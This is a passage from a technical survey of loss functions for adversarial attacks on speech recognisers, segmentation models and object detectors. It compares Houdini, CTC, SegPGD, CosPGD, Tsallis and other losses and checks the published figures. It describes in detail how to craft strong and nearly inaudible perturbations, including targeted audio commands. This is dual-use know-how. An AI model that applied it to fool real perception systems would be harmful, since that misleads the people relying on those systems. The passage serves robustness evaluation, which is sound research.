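At the smallest budget, Houdini raised the model's word error rate from 12% to 46.5%, while the CTC attack raised it to 20%. Houdini's error rate was 2.3 times as high, and its increase over the original rate was more than four times as large. The CTC attack would need a budget three to four times as large to reach 46.5%.

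The character error rates look too low for these word error rates. If a word takes about 5.5 characters, including the space, a character error rate of 4.5% means about 0.25 wrong characters per word. Houdini's word error rate of 46.5% means 0.465 word errors per word, or nearly two for every wrong character. One character error can cause at most two word errors, and only by splitting a word or joining two, so almost every character error would have to do that. In the one untargeted example that Cisse and colleagues print, the transcript of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" became "i great sinkt shink t frimsuss avir", and more than a third of the characters are wrong. The character error rates may therefore be on another scale or contain a mistake. Both attacks were presumably scored the same way, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the individual numbers.

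Cisse and colleagues also tested whether people could hear the perturbation. About 100 listeners compared original and adversarial versions of 100 clips, with at least nine listeners per clip. For each comparison, the listener heard both versions, then one of them again, and had to decide which it was. Listeners were right 53.73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Cisse and colleagues call this difference statistically insignificant, but it is borderline. If all 900 answers were independent, the standard error would be 1.7 points, and 53.73% would be 2.2 standard errors above chance. However, answers about the same clip are not independent. Even if the difference is real, it is small: if listeners guessed whenever they heard no difference, they heard one in only about 7% of trials.

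The conference version gives the 53.73% alongside a budget of 0.05. Cisse and colleagues report no listening test for the CTC attack or for the larger budgets, including the one that produced a word error rate of 96.1%. One reviewer heard buzzing in the submitted audio files and suspected a poor conversion from spectrogram back to sound. If the original clips went through the same conversion, the buzzing could have hidden some of the perturbation.

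The recordings played to Google Voice give weaker evidence, because the paper prints transcripts for only two of them. In the first, the number of word errors in a 26-word sentence rose from 3 to 17. This shows that such a recording can transfer to an unknown system, but not how often it does.

Targeted attacks on speech worked poorly. Cisse and colleagues tried to turn "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" into "a green thank saint frenzier" and got "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". In a second example, the transcript shared only the words "to", "am" and "right" with its eight-word target. When the target sounded very different from the recording, the model's mistakes did not necessarily resemble the target.

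### Houdini against probit

The conference version compares Houdini with the probit loss, which the preprint does not. At a budget of 0.05, the probit attack, using 20 noisy copies of the network, reached a character error rate of 5.97%, against 4.50% for Houdini. The probit attack took 20 times as much computation as Houdini, and listeners could always tell its recordings from the originals. Cisse and colleagues think the noise in the parameters added something like white noise to the sound.

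Probit was therefore the stronger attack by the criterion in the main speech table, damage within a fixed budget. Cisse and colleagues reasonably rejected it because people could hear its perturbations. But this means that two perturbations within the same budget can differ greatly in audibility. Comparing Houdini and CTC at equal budgets assumes that their perturbations are about equally audible, which nobody can check without a listening test for CTC.

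Cisse and colleagues also do not specify what the probit attack differentiated. The average task loss over a fixed set of 20 noisy networks is still flat almost everywhere as a function of the input, and the probit gradient used in training is taken with respect to the parameters, so they must have differentiated some smoother quantity in each noisy network.

### Separating the loss from the target

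The speech experiment changed the loss formula and also added a target. The CTC attack only pushes the model away from the correct transcript, while the Houdini attack also pulls it towards "Forty Two". The 2.3-fold gap could come from either change or both.

A controlled experiment would run the following attacks on the same recordings with the same budget, starting points, step size and number of steps. Here y is the correct transcript, and P is the probability the model assigns to a transcript.

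| Attack | Function to maximise |
|---|---|
| A: CTC | −log P(y) |
| B: target only | log P("forty two") |
| C: score difference | log P("forty two") − log P(y) |
| D: Houdini | Φ(−δg) · ℓ("forty two", y), with log P as the score |
| E: score difference, new target | log P(z) − log P(y), with z chosen for each recording |

Comparing A with C shows the effect of adding "forty two", and B tests whether the pull towards "forty two" is enough by itself. Comparing C with D isolates the effect of the Houdini formula, and comparing C with E tests the choice of target.

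C and D should give the same result, because the two losses produce the same sign steps when there is one fixed alternative, unless the gradient underflows. The entire gap would then come from the target. A real difference between C and D would point to the optimiser or to numerical problems. The word error rate in the formula is an unlikely cause, because it is 100% for "forty two" on nearly every recording.

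In the printed example, the corrupted transcript contains no trace of "forty two" and is about as long as the correct one, so the target seems to have given the attack a useful direction without ever becoming a likely output. Other fixed sentences might work better or worse, and trying several would show how much the published gap depends on this one. The loss may matter less here anyway, since *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that, for targeted attacks, the choice of loss affects the size of the perturbation less in audio than in image classification.

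The same control would be useful for pose estimation. It would use the same wrong positions and a plain sum of score differences. C and D could differ in this case because the Houdini weights change how much each keypoint counts.

There appears to be no published experiment of this kind, and no independent replication of the speech or pose comparison. Researchers still use the CTC baseline. For example, the untargeted attack with transcripts in *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) maximises the CTC loss of the correct transcript.

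## Choosing a loss for segmentation and detection

A segmentation model gives every pixel a score for each class, and most attacks on it add up one loss per pixel. If uᵢₖ is the score of class k at pixel i, and Lᵢ is the loss there, the gradient with respect to the image x is

∇ₓL = Σ (∂Lᵢ/∂uᵢₖ) · ∇ₓuᵢₖ, summed over all pixels i and classes k

The factor ∇ₓuᵢₖ depends only on the network, while ∂Lᵢ/∂uᵢₖ depends on the loss, and its size determines how much pixel i contributes to the next step of the attack. The same perturbation has to flip 100,000 pixels or more, and the sign step removes the overall length of the gradient, so only the pixels' relative contributions matter. A pixel-wise loss therefore mainly determines how the gradient is divided among the pixels.

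### Cross-entropy and the pixels that are already wrong

Let p be the softmax probability of the correct class at one pixel, and K the number of classes. The cross-entropy is −ln p. Its derivative with respect to the score of a wrong class is that class's probability, and its derivative with respect to the score of the correct class is p − 1. The squared length of the gradient at this pixel is therefore

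(1 − p)² + the sum of the squared probabilities of the wrong classes

The wrong classes share a total probability of 1 − p. The sum of their squares is smallest when they share it equally, which gives (1 − p)²/(K − 1), and largest when one class has all of it, which gives (1 − p)². So

√(K/(K − 1)) · (1 − p) ≤ length of the gradient ≤ √2 · (1 − p)

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, prove the same lower bound and a looser upper bound. Both bounds grow as p falls. On Pascal VOC, which has 21 classes including the background, the gradient has length 0.010 to 0.014 for a correct pixel with p = 0.99 and 1.01 to 1.40 for a wrong pixel with p = 0.01. One confidently wrong pixel therefore counts about as much as a hundred confidently correct ones, although only the correct ones are still worth attacking.

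A loss that keeps rising on predictions that are already wrong does no harm in ordinary classification, where the attack is over once the single label is wrong. In segmentation, the attack has to continue after some pixels are wrong. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) split the loss between correctly and wrongly classified pixels and found that the wrong pixels dominated the total during the attack. They measure progress by the share of misclassified pixels because the loss can keep rising while that share hardly changes.

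Cross-entropy does work if the attack runs for enough steps. Gu and colleagues used PGD to attack an adversarially trained PSPNet on Cityscapes. The model's mIoU was 28.79% after 10 steps, 9.29% after 40 and 3.95% after 100. Stopping after 10 steps would have made the model seem fairly robust.

### Ignoring the wrong pixels, or fading them out

The simplest remedy is to leave out every pixel that is already wrong. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, did this in dense adversary generation, the attack mentioned earlier. It draws a random wrong label for each pixel and maximises

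Σ (score of the wrong label − score of the correct label), over the pixels that are still correct

Each correct pixel contributes equally, regardless of the model's confidence, and wrong pixels contribute nothing. Wiyatno and colleagues give 200 steps as the usual limit for segmentation.

Masked cross-entropy, one of the losses that Croce and colleagues propose, also drops the wrong pixels but keeps −ln p for the correct ones. A correct pixel then contributes about 1 − p to the gradient, so pixels near the decision boundary count far more than confident ones. Masked cross-entropy gives a pixel with p = 0.51 about 49 times the weight of one with p = 0.99, while dense adversary generation weights the two equally. This difference is large, although Gu and colleagues treat dense adversary generation as a special case of their own method, with minor differences.

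With two classes, a pixel's masked loss rises to 0.69 as p falls to one half, then drops to zero when the pixel flips. An attacker who maximised this loss would therefore leave every pixel just short of flipping. The attack still works because the gradient does not reflect the drop. But APGD, a version of PGD that sets its step size according to whether the loss rises, would treat each flipped pixel as a failure. Croce and colleagues therefore apply the mask only when they compute the gradient.

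The other risk is that pixels flip back. Once a pixel is wrong, a masked loss no longer protects it, and a later step may restore the correct label. SegPGD keeps some weight on the wrong pixels for this reason:

loss = (1 − λ) · Σ cross-entropy of correct pixels + λ · Σ cross-entropy of wrong pixels

with λ = (t − 1)/2T at step t of T. At the first step λ is 0, so only correct pixels count. By the last step λ is nearly ½ and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy again. Fixed values of λ, including zero, worked less well in the tests by Gu and colleagues, while logarithmic and exponential schedules did about as well as the linear one. SegPGD changes the balance between the two groups but not the balance within each group, so confident correct pixels still count for little.

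Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, object to the hard split between correct and wrong. A pixel that crosses the boundary changes its weight abruptly, which can make the direction of the attack fluctuate. They multiply each pixel's cross-entropy by the cosine of the angle between the softmax output and the one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere:

weight = p / √(sum of all squared class probabilities)

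The cosine is near 1 for a confident correct pixel and near 0 for a confidently wrong one, and it varies continuously in between. For targeted attacks, the method uses one minus the cosine. The same idea works for tasks with no clear line between right and wrong, such as estimating motion between video frames.

Their published formula puts the cosine inside the gradient. With two classes, the product of cosine and cross-entropy is largest at p ≈ 0.42 and falls to zero as p approaches zero. Following the gradient of the whole product would therefore raise p at every pixel where it is below 0.42. To get the intended effect, an attacker has to treat the cosine as a constant when computing the gradient.

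Agnihotri and colleagues report that 100 attack steps with a perturbation budget of about 8/255 reduced a DeepLabV3 model's mIoU on Pascal VOC to 6.79% with PGD, 2.69% with SegPGD and almost 0% with CosPGD. After three steps, SegPGD made PSPNet look more robust than DeepLabV3, but the order reversed from five steps on. CosPGD correctly showed DeepLabV3 to be more robust after only three steps.

Croce and colleagues also propose the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions lie from their average. Applied to the softmax output and the one-hot label, its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

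½ · p · ln(1 + 1/p)

This factor is 0.35 at p = 1, 0.12 at p = 0.1 and 0.02 at p = 0.01. No mask is needed because the factor goes to zero with p. Croce and colleagues also tried their losses in adversarial training and got no improvement over cross-entropy. They had expected this, since a model learns nothing from its worst mistakes if their gradient vanishes.

### Tsallis cross-entropy

All of these losses fix in advance which pixels matter most. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, use a family of losses with an adjustable number q:

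L_q = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

As q approaches 1, this becomes −ln p, the ordinary cross-entropy. For q below 1 it can't exceed 1/(1 − q), so no single pixel can dominate the total. Its derivative with respect to p is

−p^(−q) = p^(1−q) · (−1/p)

and −1/p is the derivative of the cross-entropy. The Tsallis loss therefore multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by p^(1−q), and the limits derived above become

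√(K/(K − 1)) · h(p) ≤ length of the gradient ≤ √2 · h(p), where h(p) = p^(1−q) · (1 − p)

The first factor of h is small at confidently wrong pixels and the second at confidently correct ones. To find the maximum in between, set the derivative of ln h to zero:

(1 − q)/p − 1/(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = (1 − q)/(2 − q)

Matyasko and colleagues derive this peak from the lower limit alone. The tighter upper limit used here has its peak at the same place.

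| q | Loss | Factor on the cross-entropy gradient | Peak of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (1 − p³)/3 | p³ | p = 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 − p | p | p = 0.5 |
| 1 | −ln p | 1 | p = 0 |

When q = 0, the loss at each pixel is 1 − p, the probability of an error if the model drew the pixel's label at random from its softmax probabilities instead of taking the most probable class. The mean loss is therefore exactly the expected share of wrong pixels under such random draws. Like the probit loss, this loss smooths the task loss by averaging over a randomised prediction, but its average has a formula and needs no sampling.

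Unlike cross-entropy, the mean of 1 − p also handles the earlier two-pixel example correctly. It starts at 0.545. Pushing the misclassified pixel further raises it only to 0.550, whereas flipping the correctly classified one raises it to 0.750.

The randomised prediction differs from the model's actual output. If an attack lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.60 at 100 pixels, the expected number of errors in the randomised prediction rises by 39, but the decoder still labels all 100 pixels correctly.

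### How the weights compare

With two classes, a pixel's contribution is one number, the slope of its loss with respect to the score gap. The table gives this slope for each loss, divided by that loss's slope at a barely correct pixel (p just above one half). For CosPGD, the cosine is held constant.

| Loss | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9 | Just correct | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (Tsallis, q = 1) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1 | 1.80 | 1.98 |
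| Dense adversary generation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SegPGD, halfway through | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| CosPGD | 0.03 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.03 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| Tsallis, q = 0 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Tsallis, q = −2 | 0.16 | 1.17 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00002 |
| Houdini at each pixel | 0.00003 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.00003 |

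The last row applies the Houdini loss to each pixel separately, with the other class as the alternative output and a noise scale of 1. Its weight follows the normal curve, so it is largest at the decision boundary and symmetric around it. This loss concentrates on the boundary more than any other in the table and gives practically no weight to a pixel with p = 0.99.

The Tsallis loss with q = 0 is 1 − p, which has nearly the same shape as Houdini's probability Φ(−δg) but is wider. For two classes, 1 − p is the logistic function of the negative score gap −δg, and it differs from Φ(−δg/s) with s = 1.7 by less than 0.01 at any gap. A pixel-wise Houdini attack with that scale would therefore be almost the same as an attack with this Tsallis loss.

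### Which pixels to attack first

Matyasko and colleagues first tested fixed values of q. One of their models is a UPerNet segmentation network that Croce and colleagues had trained adversarially on Pascal VOC. It labels 92.7% of pixels correctly without an attack. The table shows the percentage that remains correct under attack.

| q | Peak of h | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
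| −3 | 0.80 | 90.0 | 76.4 | 32.3 |
| −2 | 0.75 | 89.7 | 75.1 | 31.6 |
| −1 | 0.67 | 89.3 | 73.9 | 31.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 88.9 | 73.1 | 34.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 88.8 | 73.9 | 38.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 89.0 | 77.4 | 52.4 |

The best q falls from 0.5 to −1 as the budget grows. With a small budget, the attack cannot flip most of the confident pixels, so the weight that a low q gives them is largely wasted. With a large budget, the attack can flip them, and it also pushes the misclassified pixels far beyond the decision boundary, where they are unlikely to flip back even without protection. Croce and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their finding that masked cross-entropy did best at large budgets and Jensen-Shannon at small ones.

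Where a loss's weight peaks seems to explain much of its strength. In the two-class case, the Jensen-Shannon weight peaks at p ≈ 0.32, close to the peak for Tsallis with q = 0.5. At 12/255, the Jensen-Shannon attack left 38.4% of the pixels correct on this model, and the Tsallis attack left 38.5%.

Since no fixed q suits every case, Matyasko and colleagues change q during the attack. They tried six linear schedules, with q starting at −3, −2 or −1 and ending at 0.5 or 1, and chose the one from −2 to 1, which had the best average rank on separate validation images. The peak begins at p = 0.75, falls only to 0.6 by the halfway point, reaches 0.5 after two thirds of the steps and then drops quickly to zero. The attack therefore concentrates on correctly classified pixels for most of the run and gives most weight to misclassified ones only at the end. The final steps probably help by keeping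 those pixels misclassified, as SegPGD's return to cross-entropy does.

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, recommend the opposite order. Their attack, EroSeg, starts with correct pixels whose confidence is below 0.8 and gradually raises the threshold, so that errors spread from uncertain pixels to stable neighbours. With their settings the threshold is

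τ = 1 − 0.2 · e^(−0.8t)

at step t, which is already 0.91 at the first step and 0.996 at the fifth. After a handful of steps, then, EroSeg is close to masked cross-entropy, with weights of 0.7 for objects and 0.3 for background.

Song and colleagues support the idea with an experiment in which attacking only pixels of confidence 1 had very little effect. But they used cross-entropy, whose gradient is zero at p = 1, so the experiment doesn't show whether such pixels are hard to flip or the attack failed because they received no gradient. EroSeg reduced mIoU to below 3% within 10 steps on Pascal VOC and beat PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, but the comparison did not include masked cross-entropy, Jensen-Shannon or Tsallis.

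### The losses under the same optimiser

Matyasko and colleagues ran the best comparison of these losses. They attacked seven models on Cityscapes, Pascal VOC and ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with about 150 classes. They used three budgets per model, for 21 settings in total. Within each setting, only the loss differed. Every attack used APGD with 300 steps and one random start, and began with twice the allowed budget before reducing it to 1.5 times and then to the budget itself. Croce and colleagues introduced this gradual reduction because attacks sometimes got stuck.

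The table gives each loss's average rank over the 21 settings, where 1 is the strongest attack. The last two columns show what remained on the robust Pascal VOC model at 12/255.

| Loss | Rank by accuracy | Rank by mIoU | Accuracy left | mIoU left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.95 | 5.86 | 53.1% | 23.2% |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 3.52 | 35.9% | 11.6% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 3.71 | 3.86 | 38.4% | 15.2% |
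| CosPGD | 2.81 | 2.57 | 34.6% | 12.6% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.43 | 2.76 | 31.5% | 10.1% |
| Tsallis, q from −2 to 1 | 1.38 | 1.57 | 30.7% | 9.7% |

Cross-entropy is clearly the wrong choice, because on this model it overstates accuracy under attack by more than 20 points. Tsallis has the best average rank for both accuracy and mIoU, and was best or tied for best in 16 of the 21 settings for accuracy and 13 for mIoU. Among the older losses, masked cross-entropy ranks best for accuracy and CosPGD ranks best for mIoU.

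Average ranks don't show how large the differences are, though. At 4/255 on the same model, all six attacks left between 88.7% and 89.2% of the pixels correct. On an adversarially trained Cityscapes model at 1/255, Tsallis came fourth, leaving 4.1% of pixels correct, compared with 2.7% for masked cross-entropy. Croce and colleagues repeated their own attacks with three random seeds and found standard deviations of up to 0.4 points, so a lead of 0.1 or 0.2 points from a single run means little. The evidence for abandoning cross-entropy is strong, but the evidence for choosing Tsallis over masked cross-entropy is weaker. Tsallis does have the practical advantage of doing well at both small and large budgets.

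CosPGD was a much stronger attack in the 2026 comparison, which used one optimiser for every loss, than in the tests by Croce and colleagues. They ran their own losses with APGD and the shrinking budget, but ran SegPGD and CosPGD with plain PGD. On the robust Pascal VOC model at 12/255, CosPGD left 56.6% of the pixels correct in their tests and 34.6% in the 2026 comparison. It also trailed SegPGD on accuracy in all 18 of their settings, contrary to the results of Agnihotri and colleagues. Part of the gap may come from the formula, because Croce and colleagues computed the cosine from sigmoids of the scores instead of the softmax. Either way, the low ranking of CosPGD in their table is not good evidence against its loss.

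### Attacking the mIoU itself

None of the losses so far accounts for class size, which strongly affects the mIoU. Benchmarks usually compute the mIoU from the pixel counts of the whole test set, so the effect of a mistake in one photograph depends on the predictions for all the others.

Croce and colleagues avoid this with an upper bound. If TP, FP and FN are the counts for one class over the whole test set, then

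IoU = TP/(TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP/(TP + FN) = accuracy on that class

so the mIoU is at most the average of the class accuracies. This average is a sum over pixels in which each correct pixel of class s counts 1/N_s, where N_s is the number of pixels of that class. An attacker can lower it one image at a time. Multiplying the masked cross-entropy of each pixel by 1/N_s gives the balanced masked cross-entropy, for which Croce and colleagues take the class sizes from the training images.

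The bound has the direction an attacker needs. If an attack reduces the average class accuracy to 10%, the mIoU can't be above 10%. (The cross-entropy that stands in for accuracy has no such guarantee.) The results on the robust Pascal VOC model show the trade-off, with accuracy first and mIoU second in each cell:

| Loss | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 40.6 | 31.5 / 10.3 |
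| Balanced masked cross-entropy | 90.4 / 67.4 | 77.4 / 38.4 | 36.9 / 6.7 |

At the two larger budgets, the balanced loss leaves more pixels correct but lowers mIoU further, as intended. At 4/255, it is worse on both measures. It achieved the lowest mIoU of the five single attacks in 15 of the 18 settings.

Matyasko and colleagues did not test the balanced loss. On the same model and budget, their Tsallis attack reduced mIoU to 9.7%, while the balanced loss reduced it to 6.7%. The two experiments seem comparable, since plain masked cross-entropy reduced mIoU to 10.1% in one and 10.3% in the other. If mIoU is the measure that matters, weighting the classes can therefore help more than refining the weights by confidence. One could combine the two by multiplying each pixel's Tsallis loss by 1/N_s, but there appears to be no published test of this.

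Class accuracy ignores false positives, and they can matter a great deal. Let U_s be the number of pixels in the test set that belong to class s, or that the model assigns to it, or both. When one pixel of class s changes to class r, simple arithmetic gives

- a fall of 1/U_s in the IoU of class s, and
- a fall of about IoU_r/U_r in the IoU of class r.

Suppose "road" has U = 10 million pixels and an IoU of 0.9, while "pole" has U = 100,000 pixels and an IoU of 0.5. Changing a road pixel to "pole" lowers the sum of the two classes' IoUs by 0.0000051. Changing it to another class as large and accurate as "road" lowers the sum by 0.00000019, about 27 times less. The balanced loss gives the road pixel the same low weight in both cases, but an attacker who wants a low mIoU should also consider which class the pixel changes to.

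Training losses that approximate the IoU include the false positives. The soft Jaccard loss (Jaccard index is another name for IoU) replaces the pixel counts with probabilities. For class c it is

1 − (sum of the class-c probabilities on true class-c pixels) / (number of true class-c pixels + sum of the class-c probabilities on all other pixels)

Suppose a small image has two "pole" pixels and one "road" pixel. The model gives the pole pixels "pole" probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, and gives the road pixel a "pole" probability of 0.6. The soft IoU is (0.3 + 0.9)/(2 + 0.6) = 0.46, so the loss is 0.54. A decoder that labels a pixel "pole" when this probability exceeds 0.5 would miss the first pole pixel and wrongly include the road pixel, so the IoU would be 1/3 and the task loss 0.67.

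Lovász-Softmax starts from the set of mistakes instead. It gives each pixel an error, which is one minus the class probability on a true pixel and the class probability itself on any other. Here the errors are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.6. It then sorts them from largest to smallest and asks how much 1 − IoU would grow if the pixels became complete mistakes in that order. The task loss would go from 0 to 1/2, then to 2/3, then to 1. The increases of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3 are the weights:

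0.7 · 1/2 + 0.6 · 1/6 + 0.1 · 1/3 = 0.48

When every error is 0 or 1, the result equals 1 − IoU. Unlike a sum with fixed weights, it therefore matches the task loss for every possible set of mistakes.

Both losses use probabilities, not their logarithms. With two classes, the softmax therefore multiplies the gradient at each pixel by p(1 − p), as in the Tsallis loss with q = 0. This factor automatically shrinks the gradient from confidently wrong pixels toward zero, and the IoU formula adds weights that depend on the class and on the other predictions. This combination looks promising for attacks, especially at moderate budgets, where values of q near 0 did well.

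Neither Croce and colleagues nor Matyasko and colleagues included either loss in their comparisons, and there appears to be no published test of either as an attack loss. The closest work is *OmniPatch* (Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), which trains an adversarial patch with several extra loss terms. One of these inverts a boundary loss from medical segmentation to break up the edges of regions. It acts on the shape of regions and does not approximate the IoU. An attacker who tried soft Jaccard would also have to decide which IoU to attack, because the weights computed from one image can differ greatly from those computed from the test-set counts.

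### Detection

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence, and the list's length can vary between images. Three steps between the network's scores and the final measure complicate the surrogate loss.

The detector first removes duplicates by keeping the most confident box, deleting other boxes of the same class that overlap it heavily, and repeating this with the remaining boxes. Suppose three overlapping boxes around one pedestrian have confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The detector keeps only the first, so a loss on the final output has no gradient for the other two. If the attack lowers the first box's confidence to 0.30, the detector keeps the second instead and still finds the pedestrian.

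The evaluation then matches boxes to real objects, usually counting a box as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with an object not already matched to a better box. If a box is the same size as the object but shifted sideways by a fraction d of its width, the IoU is (1 − d)/(1 + d), which reaches 0.5 at d = 1/3. The box counts as fully correct until the shift exceeds this limit, at which point it becomes a false alarm and the object counts as missed.

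Average precision, the usual measure for each class, ranks all boxes in the test set by confidence. In its simplest form, it sums the precision at the rank of each correct box and divides by the number of real objects. If the only two pedestrians are found at confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, with no false boxes, average precision is 1. Adding a false box at 0.95 lowers it to (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.58, but adding one at 0.7 instead leaves it at 1. The effect of a false box depends on its rank among boxes from the whole test set, so average precision does not split into separate terms for each box.

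Dense adversary generation bypasses all three steps by attacking the candidate boxes before the detector removes duplicates. Two opposite corners define a box, so an image with 100,000 pixels has on the order of 10¹⁰ possible boxes. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), the attack therefore considers only the candidates from a region proposal network, the part of the detector that suggests where objects might be. It then proceeds as follows:

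1. Give each candidate box its correct class and a random wrong class.
2. Find the boxes that the model still classifies correctly.
3. Add up the score of the wrong class minus the score of the correct class over those boxes.
4. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the image, scale it to a fixed size and add it to the perturbation.
5. Return to step 2, for at most 150 steps.

Attacking every candidate box solves the problem of duplicates, because no suppressed box is left unattacked to replace the top one. Dropping boxes that are already wrong from the loss is even more useful in detection than in segmentation. If 99 of 100 boxes around a pedestrian have the wrong class but one confident box is still correct, the detector may still find the pedestrian, and the average precision may hardly change. Dense adversary generation computes its gradient only from the remaining correct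 box, whereas with cross-entropy most of the gradient would come from the other 99.

The sum is still a rough measure of the damage. It gives a pedestrian with 100 candidate boxes a hundred times the weight of one with a single box, while average precision counts each pedestrian once. A loss that used only the highest-scoring correct box for each object would match average precision better, but its gradient would jump whenever a different box became the highest-scoring. The sum also ignores the position of the boxes and the ranking of detections across images. The perturbation also changes the input to the region proposal network, which can then produce new candidates that were not in the sum.

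The random choice of wrong labels also affects the attack. If a pedestrian's wrong class is "background", the detector only misses the pedestrian, but if the class is "chair", the detector may also report a false chair, which lowers the average precision for chairs if the box ranks high enough. However, boxes around the same object share most of their pixels, so drawing a different label for each box can make their gradients conflict. Giving them all the same wrong class would avoid this.

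The later segmentation losses cannot be applied to detection without such decisions about boxes. Song and colleagues say they had not extended EroSeg to detectors because segmentation models and detectors differ in structure. An attacker could, however, use the average-precision algorithm from direct loss minimisation to choose the alternative output for a Houdini loss.

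## Choosing a loss for speech recognition and translation

An attack on segmentation can add up one loss per pixel, because the output has exactly one label for each pixel. In speech recognition, the number of words in the output depends on the model, and the correct transcript doesn't show which part of the recording each word belongs to. A loss for speech therefore has to be based on how the model scores a whole sentence.

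### Two ways to score a sentence

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) divides the recording into short frames. For each frame, the network gives a probability to every character and to a blank, written "–" here. An alignment is a choice of one symbol per frame. To turn an alignment into text, CTC merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so "nn–o" becomes "no". The probability of an alignment is the product of its frame probabilities, and the probability of a transcript is the sum of the probabilities of all alignments that produce it.

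Suppose a recording has three frames with these probabilities:

| Symbol | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| o | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| – | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Five alignments give "no": "nno" (0.126), "noo" (0.126), "–no" (0.063), "n–o" (0.168) and "no–" (0.036). Their probabilities sum to 0.519, so the CTC loss for "no", −ln P, is 0.66.

Real recordings have too many alignments to list, so the forward algorithm sums their probabilities without listing them. It adds optional blanks around the letters of the transcript and computes, frame by frame, the total probability of reaching each position.

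| Position | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| – before "n" | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| n | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.039 |
| – between | 0 | 0.24 | 0.102 |
| o | 0 | 0.18 | 0.483 |
| – after "o" | 0 | 0 | 0.036 |

An alignment can stay at its position, move on by one, or skip a blank between two different letters. The entry for "o" in frame 3 is therefore (0.27 + 0.24 + 0.18) × 0.7 = 0.483. A complete alignment ends on "o" or on the last blank, so the total is 0.483 + 0.036 = 0.519, as before. For 500 frames and 150 characters, the table has about 150,000 entries, and every step in computing it is differentiable.

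An encoder-decoder, such as OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The encoder turns the audio into features, and the decoder predicts the next token from those features and the tokens so far. The score of a transcript is

ln P(y | x) = Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

and the last token marks the end of the text. Finding the best transcript exactly is infeasible. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step, and beam search keeps a handful of the best partial transcripts.

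### Longer sequences, larger gaps

A sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so score gaps grow with sentence length. If a model gives each of 20 correct tokens a probability of 0.99 and each token of an unrelated 20-token sentence 0.001, the gap between the two sentences is 138. If a transcript instead differs from the correct one in a single token, which has probability 0.01, and the other tokens keep their probabilities, the gap is only 4.6. At a gap of 138, the unscaled Houdini weight underflows to zero, so an attacker needs to either increase the noise scale with sentence length or use the plain score difference as the loss.

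Sequence probability also favours short outputs, since every further token multiplies it by a number below one. Suppose the end-of-text token has a probability of 0.13 at the first step, the correct first token has 0.87, and the 19 tokens after it have 0.9 each. The full sentence then has a probability of 0.118, less than the empty transcript's 0.13. An exact decoder would return the empty transcript. Greedy search picks the correct first token and goes on to produce the correct sentence, so the word error rate is still zero when the score gap is already negative.

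### CTC losses for attacks

The simplest untargeted attack maximises −ln P(y | x′), the CTC loss of the correct transcript y. This was the baseline in the Houdini speech experiments. A targeted attack instead minimises the CTC loss of a chosen transcript t.

Carlini and Wagner took the second route in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, after the targeted Houdini attacks had managed little more than similar-sounding phrases. They attacked DeepSpeech, a CTC recogniser, by minimising

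‖δ‖² + c · CTC loss(x + δ, t)

where δ is the perturbation and c is a constant. They also capped the loudness of δ and lowered the cap each time the attack succeeded. With 100 recordings and ten random target phrases for each, the recogniser wrote the target exactly in every case. The mean perturbation was 31 decibels below the recording, which means that its peak was about 3% as high. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) describes a later version with an extra penalty on any noise loud enough for a person to hear over the speech.

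The CTC loss keeps changing characters that are already right. If the target is "ABCD" and the model writes "ABCX", minimising the loss also makes the "A" more certain, which costs perturbation and gains nothing. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran a second attack that started from the first one's result. They fixed the alignment π that the recogniser had settled on and replaced the CTC loss with a hinge loss for each frame i:

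max( highest score of any other symbol − score of πᵢ, 0 )

A frame adds nothing to the loss once its target symbol scores higher than the best alternative. (The printed formula reverses the two scores, which contradicts the explanation beside it.) Each frame also has its own constant cᵢ, so one character that is hard to produce doesn't force a louder perturbation everywhere. The mean distortion fell from −31 to −38 decibels, which cuts the amplitude by more than half. Some of that improvement may come from the extra optimisation and the separate constants, since the experiment changed them along with the loss.

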